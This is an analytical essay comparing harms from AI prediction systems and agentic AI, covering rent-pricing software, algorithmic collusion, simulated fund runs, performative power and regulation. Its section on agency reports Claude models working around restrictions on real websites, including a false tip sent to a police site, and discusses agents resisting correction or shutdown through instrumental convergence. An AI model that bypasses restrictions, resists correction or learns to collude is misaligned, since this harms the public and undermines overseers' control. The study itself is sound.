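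| | Prediction system | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Working around obstacles | Does nothing more if people ignore its output | May look for another route to its goal |
| Resisting correction | Has no reason to, but people who profit from it may | May have a reason to, if correction would keep it from its goal |
| Speed | Usually that of the people who act on it | That of the computers it can use |
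| Reach | Everyone who reads the prediction, or whom others judge by it | Whatever its access permits, multiplied by the number of copies |
| Need for human cooperation | Someone has to act on the prediction | Little, once someone has granted access |
| Ease of detection | Outputs are easy to record, but their effects are hard to separate from other causes | Single actions leave traces, but there may be too many to check, and a capable agent might hide some |
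| Responsibility | Spread among a vendor and many users, who each made choices | Falls on developers and users, though none of them may have chosen the harmful act |

Agentic systems look more dangerous on most of these points, but not always because they have goals. Working around obstacles and resisting correction depend on having a goal, but speed and freedom from human approval come from letting software act, which it can do without a goal. A fixed trading rule, for example, can place orders as fast as any agent.

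### Rent recommendations and learned collusion

RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), one of its products relies on three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat at a particular property. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves the new rent and one after. The software combines these estimates with other data on supply and demand to recommend a rent.

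The three models are prediction systems. The rent recommendation is closer to agency, because the software chooses a rent based on its expected effect on the landlord's revenue. But a person still decides whether to charge that rent, unless the landlord has switched on automatic acceptance.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. It objected to the data and the design of the software more than to prediction itself. Competing landlords supplied confidential details of their leases, renewals and expected vacancies, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their rivals. The department also alleged that the software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling, and that it could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of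 America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes a RealPage executive's view that landlords using the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software.

Two months before the lawsuit, RealPage said that its customers accepted its recommendations less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The recommendations could still have a large influence on rents. For example, if a landlord who would have charged $1,600 rejects a recommendation of $1,700 and settles on $1,650, the recommendation has still raised the rent by $50.

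*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) measured the effect of such software using rents from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings that didn't. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, the buildings that used it had higher rents and more empty flats. The lower rents in the recession suggest that the software helped landlords respond faster to demand, because coordination alone would have kept their rents up.

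Calder-Wang and Kim also tested for coordination, using a model of how tenants choose between buildings. They tested whether the model fitted rents better when it assumed that each landlord maximised its own profit or that all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, the joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of the same product, but there was no significant sign of coordination between users of different products. They estimate that coordination would add an average of $25 a month to each flat's rent. They put the total for 4.2 million flats at about $1.5 billion a year, though multiplying the two figures gives nearer $1.3 billion. A White House estimate from 2024 was $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

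Calder-Wang and Kim could not examine the software, so they can't say how the coordination arose. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026) that sharing information can change prices even among landlords who don't collude.

Learning algorithms can reach high prices without a shared vendor or shared data. Suppose two hotels have no running costs, and on any night each of them sells

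100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

rooms, with prices in pounds. If each hotel sets the price that is best for itself given the other's, both charge £33.33 and earn £2,222 a night. If both charge £50, they earn £2,500. But a hotel can then cut its price to £37.50 and earn £2,812 while its rival's takings fall to £1,875. The temptation to do this usually keeps prices down. It disappears if the rival retaliates by charging £33.33 for the next two nights, because the hotel that cut its price then loses £278 on each of them, more than the £312 it gained.

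Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn this kind of retaliation on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. They could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised them again.

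Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar among simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their Q-learning traders earned more than they would have under competition, and prices became less accurate as a result. In some markets the programs kept profits high by punishing rivals who traded too aggressively. In others profits stayed high without any punishment, because all the programs had wrongly given up on aggressive trading after early bad luck and never tried it again. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss these cases.

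Most of this evidence comes from simulations, while RealPage's software has priced millions of real homes. Calder-Wang and Kim also cite a 2024 field study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In that study, prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor.

The two kinds of pricing software differ most clearly in who can be held responsible. RealPage signed contracts with landlords, hosted meetings where the landlords discussed strategy, and described its aims in writing, so the Justice Department could identify people and cite documents. American competition law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, but two hotels that each buy a learning program and tell it to maximise profit have made no agreement, even if the programs end up charging £50.

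According to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026), a federal judge in May 2026 approved a settlement that RealPage and the Justice Department had announced in November 2025. RealPage denied wrongdoing. It can still predict demand and recommend rents, but with narrow exceptions it can no longer use competitors' confidential data to generate a recommendation. Confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

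The landlords remained responsible even though they relied on software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for one of them, Willow Bridge, restricts both the pricing software the company buys and the software it makes. In October 2026, another federal court approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

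### AI investors in a simulated run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared two kinds of AI investor in a run on an imaginary mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose between redeeming their share now for a payment of 1 and staying until later. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, a number up to 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a loss, giving up 1.25 of them for every 1 it pays out.

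When θ is 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody redeems, but only 0.92 if the other 29 active investors do. An investor should stay if they expect others to stay, and redeem if they expect a run. If θ is below 0.5, everyone should redeem whatever the others do, and if it is above about 0.77, everyone should stay.

Some of the investors were Q-learning programs that played 500,000 rounds. The others were copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, each of which read a description of the fund and made one decision. Both types chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In between, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language models split even with identical instructions, with some predicting that the others would stay and some predicting a run.

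Anand and colleagues then introduced a risk of default. The fund earned the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The language models calculated the average return and behaved as before. The Q-learning investors began to redeem far too often, including at values of θ where staying was better whatever the other investors did.

The reason is how Q-learning updates its estimates. After each round, an investor's new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payment. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody else redeems, and an investor correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce the estimate to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a streak at any given point is only about 1 in 3,000, but one is likely over many thousands of rounds. The investor then redeems and no longer observes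 what staying pays, except when the program tries an action at random, which it does less and less often. Because a default affects everyone who stayed, many investors come to underestimate the value of staying at the same time.

The language models were less prone to runs but harder to predict. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investing from the instructions, fewer models chose the equivalent of redeeming. When each model instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, the models all reasoned in much the same way and came close to the behaviour that game theory predicts. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarise the work in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* and conclude that the architecture of AI is itself a source of financial instability.

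Both types of investor make their own decisions, so the experiment compares two architectures and doesn't test whether agents are more dangerous than predictors. To test that, researchers would have to give human investors a forecast and let them decide. The forecaster would face the same difficulty as the regulator who predicts bank runs. When θ is 0.7, either a forecast of no redemptions or a forecast of 30 could come true. The fund is vulnerable because investors who leave early impose costs on those who stay, whether the investors are people or programs.

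### The case that agency is decisive

Some AI safety researchers worry about much worse outcomes than high rents or a run on a fund, such as people permanently losing control of AI. The case for non-agentic designs such as Scientist AI rests largely on the claim that agency makes the decisive difference to these outcomes. The argument has five premises:

1. An agent looks for another way forward when something blocks it, while a predictor that people ignore does nothing more.
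2. Most goals are easier to reach for an agent that keeps running and keeps its access and resources, so a capable agent has a reason to resist correction.
3. An agent can carry out a plan without persuading people to take each step.
4. Agents can act faster than people can check what they are doing.
5. People can stop the harm from a predictor by ceasing to act on its output.

If all five are true, a serious mistake in an agent's goal could cause harm that nobody can stop, whereas people could always limit the harm from a mistaken predictor.

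There is now evidence from real systems that agents work around obstacles. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, but the police said it was unacceptable that detecting and reporting it took two months. A model that only estimated who had committed a murder could not have sent the tip, though a detective who trusted a wrong estimate might have done more damage than the false tip did.

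The incident also supports the premise that agents need little human cooperation, since nobody had to approve the tip. It is much weaker evidence that agents resist correction, because getting past a restriction during a task is different from preventing developers from changing the system or switching it off. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

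The argument that agents might resist correction is mainly theoretical, and AI safety researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence. An agent whose task is to keep a fund's losses below 5% can't do that if a supervisor turns it off, so it might treat the supervisor as an obstacle. Developers could try to train it to accept being turned off, so the strength of the argument depends on the reasons to think this training would fail. RealPage's software had no means of resisting correction, but a binding court order still came 21 months after the government sued, because the company and its customers had money at stake.

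Speed matters most in finance. Breeden (2026) warned about trading agents in her June speech, *Agents of change*. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that agents reacting in unison would be more dangerous if their objectives drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. She suggested that markets might need the equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is running simulations with other central banking institutions to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

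Much of Breeden's warning would also apply to prediction systems. The portfolio insurers of 1987 all responded to the same trigger in the same way, even though people at those firms could have overruled the formula. Agents would leave people less time to object. The part of the warning about drifting objectives does depend on agency, because only systems with objectives can have that problem.

The weakest premise is that people can stop the harm from a predictor by ignoring it. The harm does depend on people acting on the forecasts, but they may have good reasons to do so. In the mutual fund example, all 30 investors would do better if everyone ignored the forecast of redemptions, but an investor who ignores it while the other 29 redeem receives 0.92 instead of 1.

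The argument therefore works best for harms that require a system to keep going despite opposition, such as evading shutdown. It hardly applies to disasters in which people willingly take every step themselves.

### Great harm without an agent

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew attention to disasters of that kind in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019). They argued that people usually ask whether a harmful system malfunctioned or whether somebody misused it. Both questions focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from a technology changing the situation and incentives of many actors. They compared it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope can matter more than whatever set off the slide.

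This account does not require agentic AI. Software that tracks a rival's missile launchers could make nuclear war more likely even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. A person would still have to order the attack, and the American officers' restraint during Able Archer shows that this is a safeguard. But people should rely less on such restraint when the incentives to attack are stronger.

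In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with a slow build-up of smaller harms. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

The size of the risk depends heavily on whether such harms add up or multiply. Suppose a society has a 1% chance of collapsing after a severe shock, and then suffers five kinds of damage. If each adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 6%, but if each doubles the chance, it rises to 32%. Kasirzadeh's account depends on something closer to multiplication, which is plausible when one kind of damage makes the others harder to repair. For instance, a public that distrusts the news is harder to warn about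 a financial crisis. But nobody has measured how strongly these harms interact.

Prediction systems could contribute to most of the harms that the accumulative account describes. Rankings can spread manipulative posts, risk scores can make surveillance more useful, and shared forecasts can destabilise markets. Other contributions, such as cyberattacks that run without human direction, require agentic systems. The account therefore doesn't depend on agentic AI, though agents would make several of the harms worse. The evidence about individual harms is mixed, since most of the experiments on social media feeds found small effects or none.

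*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower way for people to lose control, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive anyone. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, companies need them as workers and customers, and culture depends on them to make and share it. This dependence gives people influence over institutions beyond their votes and purchases. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. Companies that no longer need workers may also persuade governments to stop protecting those workers.

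But this scenario needs AI that can do most people's jobs, and most jobs involve acting as well as predicting. A hospital can use forecasts to decide which patient a nurse should visit first, but it still needs the nurse. As long as people have to carry out the decisions, they can strike, resign or refuse. Prediction systems could bring about a milder version, in which officials and managers keep their jobs but follow a score and rarely use their power to refuse.

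The three accounts support the claim that great harm doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. Only structural risk gives a clear route by which prediction alone could lead to catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on agentic AI, but the agents don't have to disobey.

### The pressure to let predictors act

The comparison so far assumes that prediction systems only make predictions, but their users often have reasons to let software act on the output. Suppose a property manager spends three minutes checking each of 200 recommended rents, which takes ten hours in total. If the software automatically accepts every change of less than 2%, the manager might have only ten rents left to check, which takes half an hour.

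RealPage offered landlords this kind of automatic acceptance. The Justice Department alleged that it pushed customers to switch the feature on, made recommendations easy to accept and slow to decline, and gave landlords advisers who encouraged them to comply. The department also alleged that Greystar, another large landlord, told Willow Bridge its standard settings, including its daily and weekly limits. With a daily limit of 2% and no weekly limit, a rent of $1,500 could rise to about $1,830 in ten days without anyone approving it.

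Automatic acceptance gives a predictor an agent's speed and removes the need for human approval, but it doesn't give the software an incentive to resist when the manager switches it off. That could change if developers later train the whole system on the revenue from its own decisions. The software would then select prices for their effects on tenants and competitors, as Calvano's programs did. Because each change can seem like a minor improvement to the product, a company might build an agent without ever deciding to.

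The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would favour turning tools into agents. Branwen's reasons were that agents don't have to wait for people and that they can choose which information to gather, which makes them better predictors. Forecasting bots that do their own research fit the claim about gathering information. The advantage of not waiting for people is less certain where mistakes are expensive, as in finance, where few British firms have yet given agents broad autonomy.

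Shopping may change sooner. Breeden said that consumers and merchants had mainly used AI agents for recommendations while people made the purchases, but that companies were working to automate the purchases too. She added that relying on a human to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic". In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers reported the speech as a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

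The risks of a predictor therefore include the risks of what people are likely to build with it. A safety assessment that assumes a person will review each output becomes unreliable once users switch the review off, even if the model hasn't changed. The same problem affects the RealPage settlement, which allows automatic acceptance as long as each landlord sets its own limits, and allows the software to use rents that competitors advertise publicly. Two landlords could comply fully while their programs change rents every day in response to each other. If the vendors trained those programs to maximise revenue over time, the programs could learn by themselves to keep rents high, and the government would have no confidential data or agreement to object to.

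## Measuring how much influence a predictor has

The studies of rent software and social media feeds measured influence in different units, such as dollars of rent and degrees of warmth towards the other party. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power* (2022), propose a general measure that an investigator can apply to either. A firm's performative power is

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

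where the sum runs over every person u in U.

- **The population, U:** the people whose behaviour the investigator wants to study. |U| is their number.
- **The actions, F:** the changes the firm could make, such as deploying a different model.
- **The behaviour, z(u) and z_f(u):** what person u does now, and what they would do if the firm took action f.
- **The measure of change, dist:** how far apart two behaviours are, in whatever unit suits the case.

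E averages over chance, and the maximum picks out the action that would change people most.

Suppose 1,000 commuters cross a river each morning by a bridge or a tunnel, and 400 of them use the same route-planning app. Each commuter who switches route counts as 1, and the rest count as 0. If the app added two minutes to its forecast for the tunnel, 60 commuters would switch to the bridge. If it added ten minutes, 300 would switch. The app's power is 300/1,000, or 0.3.

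The result depends on which people and which changes to the prediction the investigator considers. Among the app's own users, its power is 300/400, or 0.75. If an exaggeration of ten minutes would be illegal, the investigator might consider only changes of up to two minutes, which reduces the app's power over all commuters to 0.06. Switches in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the app moved 150 people from the tunnel to the bridge and 150 the other way, both roads would be as busy as before, but its power over all commuters would still be 0.3.

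### What limits a firm's power

Power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of learning about them. Hardt and colleagues prove that

error after ordinary training ≤ lowest possible error + 4LP

where both errors are measured after deployment and L limits how fast the loss can change as people's behaviour changes. Any model the firm deploys moves behaviour by at most P from where it is now, so the data from two models differ by at most 2P. The proof makes this comparison twice, once for the ordinary model and once for the best one. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, a firm that ignores steering loses at most 0.04. A powerful firm might gain much more by steering, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it any gain.

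Hardt and colleagues also study power in a model of strategic classification. In the earlier lending example, raising a score costs £10 a point, so borrowers would raise theirs by at most 50 points to get a loan worth about £500. If a credit union offered a loan worth £300 without conditions, the lender's loan would be worth only £200 more, and nobody would raise their score by more than 20 points. A monopoly has the most power in this model because its customers have no such alternative.

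Personalised decisions increase power further. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 500 to 699 and the lender currently accepts everyone. With a single cut-off of 650, only people with scores from 600 to 649 would respond, and the average change across all borrowers would be about 6 points. If the lender could set each person's cut-off 50 points above their true score, everyone's score would change by 50 points.

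Competition can remove this power completely. If two lenders both use a high cut-off, either can lower its own slightly and attract all the borrowers. They keep undercutting each other until a lower cut-off would lose money. If one lender then raises its cut-off, borrowers go to the other and behave as before, so neither lender alone can change anyone's behaviour. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two firms selling identical goods are enough to drive profits to zero.

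The result requires several strong assumptions:

- The two services are perfect substitutes, and everyone chooses whichever firm offers them the better deal.
- Each firm uses a cut-off on a single score, and people with higher scores are always more likely to repay.
- Neither firm will use a cut-off that makes a loss.
- Both firms have settled on the same cut-off, and neither would gain by changing it.
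- Raising a score costs more the further a person raises it, without limit, and each unit of change costs more than one unit of value.

Few real markets come close to this. Many people use whichever search engine came with their phone, and a borrower may not know a rival lender's cut-off.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

To calculate power, an investigator has to know what people would do under a model that the firm hasn't used, which a lender's records usually can't reveal. Suppose a score predicts that an applicant whose debt payments take 40% of their income has a 20% chance of default, and 20% of such applicants do default. Suppose also that the default rate equals

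a × (debt share) + b × (predicted chance of default)

where b is the effect of the prediction, perhaps through a higher interest rate. Many pairs of a and b fit the records.

| a | b | Default rate when the score is 20% | Default rate if the score were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |

If the score is always half the debt share, all three explanations fit every applicant equally well, and collecting more records wouldn't help tell them apart. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that this is true of any predictor that always gives the same features the same score, unless the investigator can make further assumptions about how features and predictions affect outcomes.

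The lender can solve this problem by randomising its predictions and logging them. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each prediction by 5 points, applicants with the same debts will receive predictions of 15% or 25%. The default rates of these two groups will differ by 0, 2 or 5 points, depending on which row of the table is true.

Small effects require large experiments. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for the smallest useful number of people in each group:

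N = 3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. For default rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, N is about 490. For 19% and 21%, it is about 3,070. Even then the test would detect the effect only about half the time, so a careful lender would want roughly twice as many. The formula also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a high score made some people default and others repay more diligently, the two effects could cancel out and the test would find nothing.

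Making predictions at random can be unethical or illegal. A hospital can't send a curable patient to palliative care to find out whether a prediction of death fulfils itself. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, but they describe some alternatives to randomization. If a company already adds random noise to its predictions to protect privacy, researchers can use that noise. If a system turns a continuous score into a few categories, researchers can compare people just either side of a cut-off, as they did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. A complicated score can also help if the features themselves affect outcomes in a simple way, since any complicated pattern in the outcomes must then come from the score. If the features' own effects are not simple, that inference may be wrong.

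In 2015, Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam used a cut-off method to study search advertisements. Hardt and colleagues report the study's finding that the first position brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, an increase of 21%. They also prove that such a figure is a lower bound on the platform's power if users don't affect one another.

### An experiment on search results

Researchers outside a firm can sometimes randomise its output without its help. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, describe a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranged Google and Bing results before users saw them. For each new search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. One arrangement did both. Repeating a search brought back the same arrangement, so users couldn't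 discover the experiment by reloading the page.

Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024. They made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and to about 16% when the extension moved it down two. The researchers estimated the effect of adding advertisements and boxes by comparing normal pages with pages where the extension had hidden them.

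| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box. These were 3.2% of the total, or fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over all the arrangements, so the 66% is less certain than the 44% in the first row. The participants were people the researchers knew or had emailed, and they may not search the way the general public does.

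In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. If a search engine's rankings were evaluated using clicks alone, the data could therefore support several different rankings, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call them all close to performatively stable. Google's own order was still somewhat better, because its usual first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

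Google has since added AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that often appear above the results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested their effect with another browser extension on 1,065 Americans for two weeks each. Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. The summaries reduced clicks by about 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Averaged over all searches, the loss was about ten clicks per hundred searches. Hiding the summaries didn't change how highly people rated their search experience.

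*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a similar gap without an experiment. People clicked on a result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. But Google may show overviews mainly for questions with short answers, which would lead to fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by comparing the same kinds of search with and without the overview.

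### How much traffic a search engine can move

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their result to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. They modelled the experiment on the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google in 2017. Their calculation is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

so Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The first 0.8 is the share of the site's referrals that come from Google, and 0.7 is the share of those that come while the site is among the top two results. The 0.66 is the measured loss of clicks for the first result. The second 0.8 reduces it, because the effect may be smaller for a site in second place.

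Only the last of these numbers comes from the experiment. The first is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, which put Google's share of traffic to comparison shopping sites at up to 82%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues date that figure to 2022, but the decision came out in 2017, so the date Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give, 2012, is presumably right. The other two numbers are assumptions. The reduction for second place looks cautious, since the second result lost 39% of its clicks when it was moved down one place, not much less than the first result's 44%.

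If Google only moved the site down one place and added nothing to the page, the 0.66 would fall to 0.44 and the answer would fall from 30% to about 20%. If the site instead got half its referrals from Google rather than 80%, the 30% would fall to about 18%. A search engine therefore needs both a large share of a site's traffic and a strong effect on clicks to have much power over it. The 30% is a reasonable illustration, but it isn't a measurement of any particular site.

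### What the measure leaves out

The formula includes effects that spread between people, because it compares everyone's behaviour before and after the firm acts. Experiments on scattered individuals miss these effects. If the route app sends ten commuters to the bridge as a test, the bridge stays clear and all ten keep using it. If it sends 300, the bridge jams and some go back to the tunnel, so the test overstates the app's power. The feed experiments may have understated the platforms' power. Such effects matter less for search, where people rarely see each other's clicks.

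Slow effects are harder to include. Powermeter chose a new arrangement for each search, so nobody saw a worse ranking for long. An experiment on Bing for the Commission's investigation ended after a week because rearranging the results had made them noticeably worse. People who saw poor results every day might switch search engines, which would reduce Google's power. But a shop that lost 30% of its visitors might close, and restoring its ranking a year later wouldn't reopen it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment allowed two weeks for habits to change and found no effect on how often people searched, but two weeks is short compared with the life of a business.

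A calculation for one firm also misses the influence that firms share when they use the same supplier. Suppose four apps each have 100 of the river's commuters and could each persuade 75 to switch. Each app has a power of 0.075, but if all four buy forecasts from the same supplier, one error could move 300 people. The investigator should then calculate the supplier's power. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) compared the routes that four real navigation services suggested for two trips in Milan, and found an average overlap of 48% for one trip and 13% for the other.

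Even without a common supplier, firms that each have little power can have a large effect together. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of similar firms grows, their predictions approach a point that would be performatively stable for a monopoly in the same market. Each firm is then too small to gain much by steering, but their combined predictions still affect people. The funds that shared a volatility forecast were in this position.

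Finally, power is an average. If the app's 300 diverted commuters all drive down one narrow street, the people who live there suffer much more than you would expect from a power of 0.3. Power also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. An app that diverts 300 drivers away from a school has the same power as one that diverts them past a restaurant that paid for the traffic. Hardt and colleagues treat high power as a potential for harm that should be investigated further.

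## Should influence itself be regulated?

A firm with high performative power could change people's behaviour a great deal by changing its algorithm, but it may never do harm with that power. The argument for regulating influence anyway has three premises:

1. Prediction systems can cause serious harm through their influence, without being agentic.
2. Rules aimed at agency, capability or intent miss much of this harm.
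3. Regulators can identify influence well enough to apply rules to it.

The proposal that lawmakers regulate influence itself needs further support, because regulating something else, such as a market's dependence on a single supplier, might prevent the same harm at a lower cost.

### Harm that nobody in particular causes

Harm can occur without an agentic system, for example when funds sell because of a shared volatility forecast or when landlords follow rent recommendations. One objection to regulating the software is that people do the selling and set the rents, so the law should hold them responsible instead.

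Holding people liable for acting on a prediction works well when a lender turns down good borrowers because of a bad score. The lender chose to rely on the score, and a court can order it to pay compensation. Liability works badly for a bank run, because depositors who withdraw their savings have done nothing wrong and no court could identify the one whose withdrawal made the bank fail.

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) argue that looking for individual wrongs can overlook the more important problems. They define automated influence as using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. Their main examples are advertising, search results and social media feeds. "Interactional" criticisms concern the people a practice directly wrongs, while "structural" criticisms concern its effects on society,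 including who gains power from it.

One of Benn and Lazar's structural criticisms concerns "stochastic manipulation", which has a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can have a large effect on a group. Suppose a campaign shows targeted advertisements to 2 million of its opponent's supporters, and each has a 0.5% chance of switching sides as a result. About 10,000 people switch, turning a 15,000-vote defeat into a 5,000-vote win. Benn and Lazar think the wrong done to each voter is slight, partly because an attempt to manipulate someone shows less disrespect if it is unlikely to work. They object mainly to a few people having the power to sway so many.

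Benn and Lazar find a similar pattern in privacy. A company might infer a man's sexuality from his music, podcasts and browsing, even if he doesn't mind revealing any of these separately. The inference works only because the company trained a model on many other people's data. They therefore doubt that each person has a natural right to sole control over the data involved, and think that society has to decide together who should hold this kind of power.

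Benn and Lazar see a crisis of legitimacy. A few companies shape what people see and do, using systems the public can't inspect, and they argue that individual users' consent does little to justify this. They see no easy remedy. In their view, requiring platforms to promote reliable information would give the companies even more power over public debate, and giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse.

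Benn and Lazar's account supports the premise that influence can do serious harm even when it barely wrongs any individual. It gives less support to creating a new regulator, because the regulator would itself gain power over what people see. Their definition covers only interventions intended to shape behaviour, so it leaves out most volatility forecasts. They also accept that targeted advertising has little effect on most individuals. Its effect on whole electorates is about as uncertain as the effect of social media feeds on polarisation.

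### Rules about capability and intent

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a good test of what existing rules miss because it covers predictors as well as agents. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, lists predictions alongside content, recommendations and decisions as outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

That wording in the definition helps determine only which software the law covers. A model that moves a bond market and one that sorts holiday photographs can both meet the definition. The developer's obligations then depend on other tests, several of which concern capability or intent.

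Under the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The definition therefore excludes the risk that a small statistical model leads a thousand funds to sell, even if the selling crashes a market.

The main American proposals also focus on the most capable models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The volatility model would presumably fall outside all three, because it is far less capable than the leading AI models.

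The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if someone intends to use it to influence an election or how people vote. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, this is to protect democracy and prevent undue outside interference with the right to vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes the draft as requiring that a system be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". The draft includes software that targets political advertisements, chatbots that campaign for a candidate, and apps that match voters with parties. It leaves out general recommender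 systems, though it acknowledges that they can influence political opinions.

This test does not depend on whether a system actually influences anyone. A campaign chatbot would be high-risk even if it persuaded nobody, while X's feed algorithm probably would not be, even though it made users' opinions more conservative in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes most of the draft but wants it to cover recommenders that a platform has tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

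Companies need to know in advance which rules apply to them, which is a good reason to use intent as the test for duties that apply before release. A developer knows what it built a system to do, but may not find out how the system affects voters until after the election. The need for advance notice doesn't explain why a platform should have no further duties once an experiment has shown an effect.

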